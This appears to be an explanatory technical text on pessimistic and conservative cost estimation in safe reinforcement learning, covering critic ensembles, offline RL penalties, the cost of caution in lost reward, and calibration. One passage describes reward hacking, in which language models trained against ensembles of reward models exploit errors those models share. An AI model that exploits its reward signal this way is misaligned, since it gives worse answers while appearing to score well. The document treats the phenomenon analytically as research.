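Their algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning, lets the designer adjust the bias by changing the number of critics, N. It takes the lowest of N estimates for each action, then chooses the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Lan and colleagues derived the resulting bias for actions of equal value, with independent errors uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. Their formula gives these figures for eight actions, without the discount factor. The last column reverses the signs for a cost critic, which takes the highest of N estimates for each action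 and then chooses the action whose highest estimate is lowest.

| Number of critics | Bias in reward estimate | Bias in cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78τ | −0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ | −0.40τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ | +0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ | +0.44τ |

With eight actions, the higher of two cost critics' estimates is still too low, which may help explain why using the higher estimate reduced but didn't remove the underestimation in Gao and colleagues' navigation tasks. With only two actions, the same rule would already be slightly cautious. So the number of critics needed depends on how many similar options the system chooses from. If the system uses the maximum, adding critics to make the ensemble more reliable also increases the margin. The mean plus k standard deviations depends much less on the number of critics.

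### Dropping the lowest predicted costs

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that clips a whole distribution of outcomes. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, which are possible totals of reward or cost that divide the distribution into equally likely parts. COX-Q pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics, drops some of the highest for reward and some of the lowest for cost, and learns from the rest. This technique, called truncated quantile critics, was originally a correction for overestimated rewards.

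Suppose one cost critic predicts 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and another predicts 0, 1, 5, 9 and 15. The ten values average 6. Dropping the lowest two raises the average to 7.5. An engineer who copied the reward rule and dropped the highest two would lower it to 3.6, because that removes the predictions of the worst accidents.

This margin reflects randomness in outcomes as well as lack of data. If two critics both correctly predict an even chance of 0 or 20, dropping some of the zeros still raises the estimate above the true mean of 10. A designer who wants the margin to disappear once the system has enough data would therefore need to drop fewer values over time or use another method.

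Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in a driving simulator with dense traffic, running each trained policy 2,000 times per scenario. The table shows collisions, and one column shows overtaking runs that ended because the car hadn't reached its goal within a minute. ORAC, which explores more optimistically, here used the same truncated critics as COX-Q.

| Method | Collisions at intersection | Collisions at T-junction | Collisions while overtaking | Timeouts while overtaking |
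|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 33 | 55 | 194 | 2 |
| CAL | 23 | 36 | 186 | 1 |
| ORAC | 18 | 28 | 97 | 887 |
| COX-Q | 12 | 21 | 99 | 0 |

ORAC and COX-Q, which both use truncated critics, each had about half as many overtaking collisions as CAL. However, ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking runs. COX-Q had no timeouts, so ORAC's exploration method probably caused these failures, not the truncation. Collision counts don't show this difference, so tests of a cautious system should also record how often it fails to complete its task.

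The results come from a single training run per method, so the gap between 12 and 18 collisions could easily be chance. COX-Q also had more unsafe events than CAL during training (1,123 against 739 at the intersection). And 12 collisions in 2,000 runs is still a lot, since Li and colleagues set a cost of 10 per collision and a limit of 0.01, which would allow only 2 collisions if we ignore the discount.

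### The highest of several cost critics

Latent Q-Barrier, a shield built by Kwon and colleagues, compares the highest of four predictions of an action's harm with the amount of harm still allowed. If the highest prediction exceeds that amount by x, the shield multiplies the action's chance of being selected by e^(−x), then rescales all the chances so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the critics predict 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 3. Using their maximum, 3, multiplies the action's chance by 0.37, whereas using their mean, 2.1, would multiply it by 0.90. The maximum therefore strongly discourages the action, but the robot may still take it.

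Kwon and colleagues added the shield to a policy that adapts to new tasks without retraining. For a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the average cost per episode fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the reward rose from 248 to 324. For a simulated two-legged runner, the cost fell by 81%, but the reward also fell by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors in the shield's model of the runner's movements made the shield overcautious. These experiments compare the whole shield with no shield, so they don't measure how much the maximum contributed.

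A separate check shows why the maximum isn't a reliable upper bound. The researchers tested whether each prediction was at least as large as the cost of the next step plus the lowest predicted cost afterwards. This held for about 70% to 90% of steps, depending on the task. Using the maximum instead of the mean improved the figure in three tasks and worsened it in two, which makes sense because the maximum raises the prediction for the next state as well as the current one. The check measures only whether the critic is consistent with itself. Finding out whether its predictions are too low requires comparing them with the harm that occurs, as Gao and colleagues did.

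### Optimism in planning, pessimism about cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts with a safe but conservative policy that might come from a simulator or recorded data. It also trains an ensemble of models to predict the result of each action. Where their predictions differ, SOOPER raises the predicted cost. When it plans in simulation, it also adds a reward bonus for visiting these same uncertain places.

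The two adjustments don't cancel because the cost estimate controls what the system may do in the real world. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if the safe policy took over after the next action. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over immediately.

Suppose the robot's limit is 10, it has already used 4 and the models predict another 5. If the models agree, the total is 9, so the new policy can continue. If disagreement adds 2, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over. SOOPER adds the penalty at every predicted step, so a small disagreement can have a large effect. At a γ of 0.99, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds 5 to the total.

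During planning, SOOPER ends a simulated run where the safe policy would take over and credits the run with a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can do better. Without this rule, costs stayed high in the two tasks examined.

SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout training in all five of the main simulated tasks. It also trained directly on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. The car earned about twice the reward of the original safe policy and met its limit in all five training runs. In a simulated balancing task, putting more weight on disagreement kept the policy within its limit more consistently but earned somewhat less reward.

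Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe with high probability if the starting policy is safe and the system's true behaviour lies within the models' uncertainty range. In their experiments, they estimate that range from the disagreement among neural networks, which can be too small. The proof therefore supports the design, but engineers still have to test whether the ensemble's range contains the system's true behaviour.

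### Capping the ingredients of an estimate

Clipping can also hide a danger when it is applied to an intermediate step of a calculation. Suppose engineers want to predict a robot's average cost per trip under a new policy from 100 trips it made under the old one. The robot squeezed past a reversing van on 2% of trips under the old policy and would do so on 40% under the new one. To correct for this difference, the engineers multiply each trip's cost by an importance weight, which is the probability of the robot's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. A trip past a van gets a weight of 40/2 = 20, and any other trip gets 60/98, or about 0.61.

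Two of the 100 trips went past a van, and one of those caused a harm with a cost of 100. No other trip had any cost. The estimate for the new policy is

(20 × 100)/100 = 20 per trip

Large weights make such estimates unstable. If neither van trip had caused harm, the estimate would have been 0, and if both had, it would have been 40. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this instability. A cap of 5 narrows the possible range to between 0 and 10, but it also lowers the estimate for this log from 20 to 5, so a policy that was well over a limit of 10 now passes.

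Costs can't be negative, so a cap on the weights can only lower the estimate. The same cap makes a reward estimate cautious if all the rewards are positive. But if the designer has recorded harm as a reward of −100, the cap changes the estimate from −20 to −5, which understates the harm. Long trips make the problem worse because the weights for successive decisions multiply. Five decisions that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a weight of 32.

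Engineers can detect the missing risk from the average weight. It should be close to 1 before capping, and in this log it is exactly 1. Capping lowers it to 0.7, so the calculation leaves out 30% of the new policy's behaviour, all of it trips past vans. The estimate would be 5 if those trips were all harmless and 35 if they all caused harm. Reporting both figures makes it clear that 100 trips aren't enough to determine whether the policy meets a limit of 10. The engineers can then collect more van trips in a simulator or on a closed course.

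Another common cap limits the cost of a single step so that rare, extreme values don't disrupt training. If a scrape has a cost of 5 and a serious collision has a cost of 100, a cap of 10 makes the collision count as only twice as bad as the scrape. Engineers can check for this by listing the most harmful events in the training data and comparing their original costs with those used to train the critic.

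### When the members are wrong together

An ensemble can only reveal errors where its members' estimates differ. Cost critics usually learn from the same stored experience, so if that experience includes no icy pavements, they may all give similar risk estimates that are far too low.

Saglam and colleagues give a formula for the minimum of two critics with correlated errors, and reversing its sign gives the formula for the maximum. If both errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the maximum adds σ√((1 − ρ)/π) on average. A similar calculation gives the results for a large ensemble with k = 2. All figures except those in the last column are in units of σ.

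| Correlation ρ | Added by the higher of two critics | Disagreement in a large ensemble | Typical error of its mean | Chance that the true cost exceeds the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 42% |

As the correlation between members' errors rises, the ensemble's mean becomes less accurate while its members agree more. At a correlation of 0.9, the true cost is above the estimate a quarter of the time, even with a margin of two standard deviations of the members' estimates. Adding members doesn't help, because the error they share doesn't average out.

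Researchers have studied this problem in reward models, which learn from people's judgements of which answers are better and then score a language model's answers. A language model trained to get high scores may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. In some ensembles, the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the final stage of training. In others, the members also had different pretraining seeds.

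Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model but did not eliminate reward hacking. The ensembles with separately pretrained members generalised better than the other kind. In some cases every member made the same type of mistake, so combining their scores gave no protection.

Later work supports this conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that models with different seeds or designs can still share the errors that optimisation finds. It also describes an experiment in which Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that choosing new training examples by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. They attributed this partly to the ensemble's members all starting from the same language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles are still the most common way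 to measure uncertainty in reward models.

Engineers can't detect shared errors from the ensemble's output alone. They can compare its disagreement with measured error on cases it has never seen, including conditions missing from its training. If disagreement is as low on ice as on dry ground but the error is much larger, the margin isn't accounting for the extra error. They can also keep one critic out of the ensemble and track its predictions as the policy improves. If the ensemble's predicted cost keeps falling and the spare critic's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar pattern when training a language model to raise its score from one reward model failed to raise its score from another trained on the same data. However, a spare critic may share the ensemble's errors, so its agreement doesn't prove that the policy is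 safe.

The best remedy is to make the members differ in meaningful ways, such as by training some of the robot's critics on different streets or giving them different sensors. Li and colleagues warn that COX-Q may suppress differences between its critics, because pooling their predictions makes them learn in similar ways. They suggest adding a different fixed random function to each critic so that their predictions still differ where data is scarce.

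### A margin tuned on easy cases

An ensemble adds almost no margin until its training data include some harm. If the data contain no collisions, every critic learns to predict a cost of about zero. The mean and standard deviation of the predictions are then both close to zero, so no reasonable value of k gives a useful margin.

CAL had a milder form of this problem. Early in training, it overestimated cost as intended on a hopping robot with a speed limit, where cost is easy to learn, but not on PointButton2, where collisions are rarer. COX-Q had similar trouble in navigation tasks with rare costs. Li and colleagues found that dropping too many values could slow learning in those tasks, so they replaced the truncation with another pessimistic estimate. The critics still underestimated cost early on, and the policies broke their limits.

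Engineers can see this failure by plotting predicted and measured costs during training. The predictions start too low and catch up only after enough accidents have happened. Raising k would do little at that stage. Accident examples from recordings or a simulator would help more, as would a safe policy that can take over, like SOOPER's.

Even when the critics' training data includes some harm, a k that works on average may be too small for difficult cases, where the margin matters most. Suppose engineers want the estimate to be at least as high as the true cost in 95% of cases, and they test it on 900 ordinary situations and 100 difficult ones, such as children playing between parked vans. If the estimate is high enough in all the ordinary situations but in only half of the difficult ones, it still meets the 95% target.

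Engineers should therefore report results for difficult cases separately and use them to choose k. That k may be much too large for an empty pavement if the critics still disagree there. If the robot stops needlessly as a result, collecting more data on ordinary streets should reduce the disagreement, and so the margin, without weakening protection near the vans.

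## Pessimism when the data are fixed

Collecting more data is often the best remedy for an unreliable estimate, but it isn't always possible. A hospital can't try out doubtful treatments, and a robot company may have only last year's logs. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience. Its main difficulty is that, without new trials, the policy's overestimates go undetected.

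Suppose operators drove the delivery robot by remote control. When a van blocked the pavement, they waited behind it (action A) 100 times, with an average reward of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. They went round it on the road (action B) only 4 times, averaging 0.90. If the true average for B is 0.50, those four trials were lucky. A robot that learns by trial would choose B, and two more typical results would bring B's average down to 0.77, below A's. A policy learned only from the logs would also choose B, but it would get no new results to correct the estimate. Retraining on the same logs repeats the mistake, and testing on a held-back part of them hardly helps, because it contains few or no examples of B.

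Bootstrapping makes the problem worse. A learning target may depend on a next action that no operator ever took, so the network has to extrapolate. If it overestimates that action's value, the error spreads to its estimates for earlier steps. When a robot in service takes a route that is worse than predicted, the outcome reveals the error. Offline training gets no such feedback, so it corrects neither the original overestimate nor the errors that follow from it.

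### Subtracting a penalty for scarce data

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer trials. With a penalty of 1/√n for n trials, the two actions score

A: 0.80 − 1/√100 = 0.70

B: 0.90 − 1/√4 = 0.40

so the robot waits. Statisticians call such a score a lower confidence bound. The square root appears because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a penalty of 1/√n is at least two standard errors. A smaller penalty would also work here. If the penalty is c/√n, A wins once c exceeds 0.25.

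For a cost critic, the program adds the penalty to the estimated risk. If waiting caused harm in 20 of 100 trials and going round caused harm in none of 4 trials, the cautious estimates are 20% + 10% = 30% for waiting and 0% + 50% = 50% for going round.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof of why this works. Suppose every true average lies within b of its estimate, where b is larger for actions with fewer trials. The chosen action has the highest value of estimate minus b, so

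true value of chosen action ≥ its estimate − its b ≥ best action's estimate − best action's b ≥ best action's true value − 2 × best action's b

The robot therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. The loss is at most 0.2 if waiting really is best, but it could be as much as 1.0 if going round is best, and on this scale a bound of 1.0 guarantees nothing.

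The penalty helps less when the whole situation is unfamiliar. If the operators never drove on ice, every action there gets the same large penalty and their ranking doesn't change. The penalty then matters only if the system compares the score with a fixed limit and has a safe fallback when no action passes.

### Conservative Q-learning

Counting trials works for a short list of actions, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same situation twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the penalty into the training of a reward critic instead. The critic minimises

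α(E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here E_π averages over the actions the current policy would choose in the recorded states, and E_D averages over the recorded actions. The first term lowers the predicted reward of the policy's choices, and the second, which has a minus sign, raises the predicted reward of recorded actions. The third is the ordinary training loss, which moves each prediction towards its bootstrapped target. The weight α sets the strength of the pessimism.

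We can work out the combined effect by treating each state and action as a separate entry in a table. If the policy takes an action with probability π and the operators took it with probability β, the prediction that minimises the loss is

Q = target − α(π/β − 1)

Suppose the policy would go round the van 80% of the time, while the operators did so 10% of the time. With α at 0.1, the estimate for going round falls by 0.7. The policy would wait 20% of the time and the operators waited 90% of the time, so the estimate for waiting rises by about 0.08. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate falls by 0.54. If the policy acted exactly as the operators did, the two terms would cancel and the estimates would stay the same.

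So CQL lowers the estimate for the policy as a whole, but it can raise the estimates for individual actions. For an action with no records, the third term does not counteract the penalty, so in a table the estimate would fall without limit. The penalty depends on the mix of actions in the logs, not on the number of logs, so engineers need to reduce α themselves as the data grow.

### Overestimating the chance of failure

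If engineers used CQL unchanged for a cost critic, it would predict less harm for exactly the actions with the fewest records. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* therefore reverses the sign of the first two terms:

α(E_D[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½E_D[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

Q_C is the predicted probability of a catastrophic failure. With the same proportions and an α of 0.01, the predicted risk of going round the van rises by 7 percentage points, and that of waiting falls by about 0.8 points. This method, called CSC, learns by trial and error, although engineers can start it off with recorded data.

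CSC uses the critic twice. During training, a multiplier λ penalises the policy for predicted failures, and a separate restriction keeps each update small. When the robot acts, a filter checks each proposed action. The program draws up to 100 actions from the policy, and among those with a predicted risk of at most ε, it takes the one with the lowest. If none passes, it takes the lowest-risk action anyway. The threshold is

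ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With a γ of 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, ε is 0.02%. If the recent rate rises to 4%, ε becomes negative. No probability can be that low, so the fallback then chooses every action.

CSC was tested in five simulated domains. In two, a point and a car each had to cross a maze without getting stuck in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, or push a block without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task rewards. CPO and an ensemble-based method also got close to zero failures eventually, but CSC got there much earlier in training.

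Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ at zero, quite a few failures occurred early on, though the rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. Like the ensembles in the previous section, the critic can't give useful warnings until its data include some failures.

The researchers also prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each update. The amount of overestimation is subtracted in this limit, so more pessimism lowers it. But the limit also includes a term for the change in the policy, which is divided by (1 − γ)². When γ is 0.99, this multiplies the term by 10,000, so the limit can easily exceed 100%. The proof is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for any particular failure rate.

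### Why one overestimate can be enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) make the general case for pessimism in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. They prove that the loss from picking the option with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if at least one good option isn't underestimated by much, and the second is the largest overestimate of any option.

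Suppose a company compares 1,000 policies. The best is worth 10 and has an estimate of 9.5, and the other 999 are worth 6 or less. Underestimating all 999 would do no harm. But if one that is worth 4 has an estimate of 10, the company picks it and gets 4 instead of 10. A method that minimises average error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though only the overestimate changes the company's choice here.

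Now let u_good be the uncertainty about a policy as good as the best, let u_max be the largest uncertainty about any policy, and let w be the share of the uncertainty that the method subtracts. The guarantee becomes

loss ≤ (1 + w)u_good + (1 − w)u_max

If u_good is 0.1 and u_max is 2, the loss is at most 2.1 with no penalty, 1.15 with half the penalty and 0.2 with the full penalty. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for every policy, the guarantee is 0.2 whatever the penalty, so pessimism improves the guarantee only when the records cover some policies better than others. Buckman and colleagues say that the best penalty weight, w, generally lies between 0 and 1. In their formula, reducing the penalty below its full value never improves the guarantee, so only typical performance can justify a smaller one.

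Buckman and colleagues argue that worst-case guarantees matter for ordinary problems because the worst case is close to what usually happens. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the records contain little information about most of them. An unpenalised method will therefore overestimate the value of several bad policies and probably choose one. This can happen even with almost unlimited data from a near-perfect operator, because those data don't show how the alternatives would perform.

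Jin, Yang and Wang reached a similar conclusion in 2020. According to Xiao and colleagues, the 2020 result is that the pessimistic method's worst-case performance is close to the best possible when problems are weighted by how much outcomes vary under the best policy. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) identifies coverage as the limiting factor offline. Coverage is how well the records include the situations that the new policy would meet. Poorer coverage increases the amount of data needed, and halving the permitted error requires about four times as much data. If the policy would visit situations that are missing from the records altogether, no amount of similar data is enough without further assumptions. Steier advises estimating coverage first and holding back deployment if it is poor.

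### When optimism does as well

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that pessimism is simply the best rule. They studied a single choice among several actions with a fixed number of recorded trials for each. Their family of rules picks the action with the highest

average + c/√n

A negative c makes the rule pessimistic and a positive c makes it optimistic. With c at zero, it picks the action with the highest average. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a worst-case loss much below 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried action. That action could be the best or the worst, and no rule can make up for the missing trials. The paper also proves that every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as c isn't too large in either direction.

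This is a weaker endorsement of optimism than it sounds. With two actions and average rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee drops below 1 only when each action has about 210 trials. Before that it rules nothing out. The result means that worst-case loss is the wrong test for choosing between the rules, since they differ a great deal on particular problems:

| Rule | Does well when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | At least one good action has many trials |
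| Highest average | A good action and all the actions worse than it have many trials |
| Optimistic | All the actions worse than some good action have many trials |

Competent operators choose good actions often and dangerous ones rarely, so a pessimistic rule applied to their logs picks something they did well, while an optimistic rule picks something they had reason to avoid. If the logs instead come from a study of bad driving, with many trials of every poor action and hardly any of the good ones, the pessimistic rule picks a well-documented bad action and the optimistic rule picks a good one.

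If chance determined which actions had many trials, pessimism would usually do better than optimism. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, the pessimistic rule has at least a 50% chance of having a better guarantee than the optimistic rule when one of two actions has many trials, and at least a 99.6% chance when five of ten do. In their simulations, each rule won about half the time with two actions, and the pessimistic rule's share of wins quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew. But in simulations with 100 actions, the optimistic rule won when the data contained few trials of the best actions and many of the rest.

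No rule performs best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues construct two mirror-image problems in which the better action in one is the worse action in the other, so a rule that leans towards the right action in the first will lean towards the wrong one in the second. As the data grow, the ratio of a rule's loss on a problem to the loss of the best rule for that problem can grow without limit.

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide each loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the same records. On this weighted measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a slowly growing factor of the ideal, while the other two can do arbitrarily worse. Pessimism is therefore a good choice if the records are informative about the best action, as records from competent operators are. Xiao and colleagues use this result to describe what pessimism is good at, and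 don't claim it proves that everyone should use their measure.

Another reason to prefer pessimism for a robot on a street is that the theory is based on average reward, and an untried action that injures someone may be unacceptable even if trying it would raise that average. If the logs contain only bad driving, recording some good driving is better than letting the robot try actions that aren't in the logs.

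### What caution costs in reward

Researchers usually test offline methods under safety limits on DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs in simulated tasks. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return for the task and 1 to the highest, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven methods on eight robot tasks and nine driving tasks. These are the averages for four of them:

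| Method | Reward, robots | Cost, robots | Reward, driving | Cost, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

BCQ-Lagrangian controls cost with an adjustable multiplier and often exceeds the limit. CPQ assigns high costs to actions that are missing from the records. It met every limit in the nine driving tasks, but its reward was negative on all of them. FISOR permits only actions after which it predicts the system can stay safe. MoViL, Wang and Zhang's own method, also predicts whether the system can stay safe, but it learns from yes-or-no labels.

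MoViL had both a lower cost and a higher reward than FISOR, so how much reward a method loses by being cautious depends partly on how well it distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones. Wang and Zhang tested this on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, where they could calculate which states were actually safe. FISOR classified no unsafe states as safe, but it classified 5.5% of safe states as unsafe. MoViL classified 0.4% of unsafe states as safe and 0.6% of safe states as unsafe. If each missed danger were 99 times as bad as each false alarm, FISOR would still be better when more than about a tenth of states were unsafe.

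Tighter limits also reduce reward. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained their method, O3SRL, on four tasks under three cost limits. The average reward was 0.58 at a limit of 40, 0.47 at 20 and 0.42 at 5. As the limit tightened from 40 to 5, reward fell from 0.53 to 0.25 for a rolling ball but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for a drone. At the tightest limit, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all eight tasks. FISOR, which aims for no violations, exceeded it on two.

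*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) tests BCRL, a method that tracks how much of the permitted cost remains and rules out actions whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds that remainder. BCRL met the limit on all 38 tasks. On 21 of them, its average reward was 0.38 with a cost of 0.57, while another method, CDT, earned 0.54 with a cost of 1.06. Staying safely within the limit therefore reduced average reward by about 0.16.

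Brahmanage and Kumar also used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait to train policies for steering a vessel through heavy traffic. They counted a close encounter when the vessel came within 555 metres of another ship. The last column of the table shows the number of extra failed trips per close encounter avoided, both relative to the recorded captains.

| Policy | Trips with a close encounter | Trips completed | Failed trips per encounter avoided |
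|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | – |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.0 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 3.9 |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 5.9 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 5.3 |

The CCAC policy had the lowest rate of close encounters, but it never reached its destination and averaged 21 metres per second, nearly five times the captains' speed. The other ships in the simulation replayed their recorded routes and couldn't react, so the encounter rates may not carry over to real traffic.

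### How much depends on the cost critic

Pessimism doesn't make up for an inaccurate critic. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how far their method can exceed the permitted cost. Part of that limit shrinks as training continues, but another part comes from the critic's error on the fixed data, which further training doesn't reduce.

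Their cost critic raises the predicted cost of the policy's actions, as CSC does, but has no term that lowers the predicted cost of recorded actions. An action that the policy takes exactly as often as the operators did still gets a higher estimate, so some margin remains even where records are plentiful. They also add an ensemble margin. On four simulated running tasks, the resulting policies met every limit, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88.

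In the same tests, CPQ was too cautious on one task and unsafe on another. With a four-legged runner, it had a reward of −1.01 and no cost. With a two-legged one called HalfCheetah, it had a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 14.7. Its results also differ between papers. On a task in which a car drives in circles, Wang and Zhang report a reward of 0.49 and a cost of 4.48 for CPQ, while Chemingui and colleagues report 0.71 and 0.00 under a cost limit half as high. Different settings could explain the gap, and so could chance, since both papers averaged only three training runs. Engineers therefore can't assume that a pessimistic method will be safe on their task just because it was safe in a published test.

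Wang and Zhang's experiment with MoViL suggests how the cost critic can fail. MoViL normally imitates the best low-cost recorded runs and uses the critic only when its safety check rejects the imitated action. When they made the policy always take the action with the lowest predicted cost, reward fell substantially and the actual cost was higher than with the full method. This is probably because the lowest estimates tend to be too low.

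Training MoViL's safety estimates on a quarter of the data gave about the same reward and cost on three tasks as using all of it, although the imitation policy and cost critic stayed fixed in that test. Removing the step that calibrates the safety probabilities increased the cost but hardly changed the reward.

### Signs of too much pessimism

The clearest sign of excessive pessimism is a cost far below the limit with a reward near or below zero. On Brahmanage and Kumar's nine driving tasks, CCAC averaged a reward of −0.06 and a cost of 0.07. BCRL earned 0.69 on the same tasks with a cost of 0.81, so CCAC could have driven better by using most of its remaining permitted cost.

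A policy can also end up merely imitating the operators' recorded behaviour. Some methods penalise any departure from that behaviour instead of measuring uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues show that one such family reduces to pure imitation once the penalty's weight reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Even with unlimited data, these methods may never find the best policy. They also perform poorly when the logs mix a few expert runs with many random ones, whereas a penalty based on uncertainty can still favour the expert's actions.

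A policy that copies the operators is only as safe as they were. Guo and colleagues prove that a policy close to the recorded behaviour has an expected cost no higher than the operators' plus an amount that grows with the policy's distance from that behaviour. If the operators often clipped kerbs, a robot that copies them will too. Engineers can check for copying by training a plain imitation policy on the same logs. If the two policies choose the same actions almost everywhere, the critics add nothing and the simpler policy would do.

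A pessimistic critic can leave the system with no permitted action. Suppose a robot has 10 units of permitted cost left and the safest available action has a true expected cost of 8. A critic that adds a margin of 3 to every estimate puts that action at 11, so no action is permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that their budget update always leaves at least one permitted action, but the proof assumes exact costs. Engineers should log how often the system falls back on a default action and repeat the calculation without the margin. If permitted actions reappear, the margin is the cause; otherwise the limit itself may be impossible to meet, as it was in Brahmanage and Kumar's grid world when the movements became too random.

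Wrong exclusions can also spread. If MoViL mistakenly labels a safe state unsafe, the state before it may seem to have no safe continuation, so the method excludes that one too. Wang and Zhang prevent some of these errors by keeping any state that was followed by enough safe steps in the recorded data. Without that protection, reward fell and safety violations increased.

Varying how much evidence of safety a state needed to stay on the permitted list revealed a similar turning point. On a drone task, raising the requirement from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced both safety cost and reward. At 0.3, reward fell further but cost rose again. An engineer who sees reward and safety both get worse as the margin tightens should loosen it.

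## Calibrating risk estimates and limiting the miss rate

The formula that sets a threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm works only if the risk estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the situations with an estimated risk of 1% turn out to be dangerous. A pessimistic critic is miscalibrated by design, and many ordinary classifiers are miscalibrated unintentionally. Engineers can either correct the estimates or leave them unchanged and set the threshold based on the share of hazards the system is allowed to miss.

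### Reading a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, engineers take labelled cases that the model did not see in training and sort them into bands by predicted risk. They then plot the share of dangerous cases in each band against the average prediction. A calibrated estimator's points lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean that the estimator understates risk. For the delivery robot, the (invented) figures behind the diagram might be these:

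| Predicted risk | Situations | Average prediction | Share that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 8,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 1,500 | 1% | 2% |
| 2% to 20% | 400 | 8% | 8% |
| Above 20% | 100 | 60% | 30% |

If the robot stops at an estimated risk of 1%, the error in the top band changes nothing, because the robot would stop there anyway. The error in the second band matters much more, because the estimator reports half the true risk and the robot may drive on when the true risk is almost 2%. A check of the overall average would miss this underestimate and suggest that the estimator overstates risk, since it predicts 115 dangerous situations and only 100 occur.

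The usual summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |observed share − average prediction|

For the robot, this is 0.15 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.45 percentage points, which looks excellent. However, two-thirds of it comes from the top band, where the error is harmless. Because the gaps are absolute values, the total also doesn't show whether the risk was overestimated or underestimated. The gap in the second band would still be one point if none of the situations there had been dangerous. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, but for the robot that is again the gap in the top band.

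Bands that are too wide can also hide the problem. With the 15 equal-width bands that Guo and colleagues used, the lowest would run from 0 to 6.7% and include at least 95% of the robot's situations. For a threshold of 1%, several narrow bands between about 0.25% and 4% are better, provided each contains enough hazards for a meaningful comparison.

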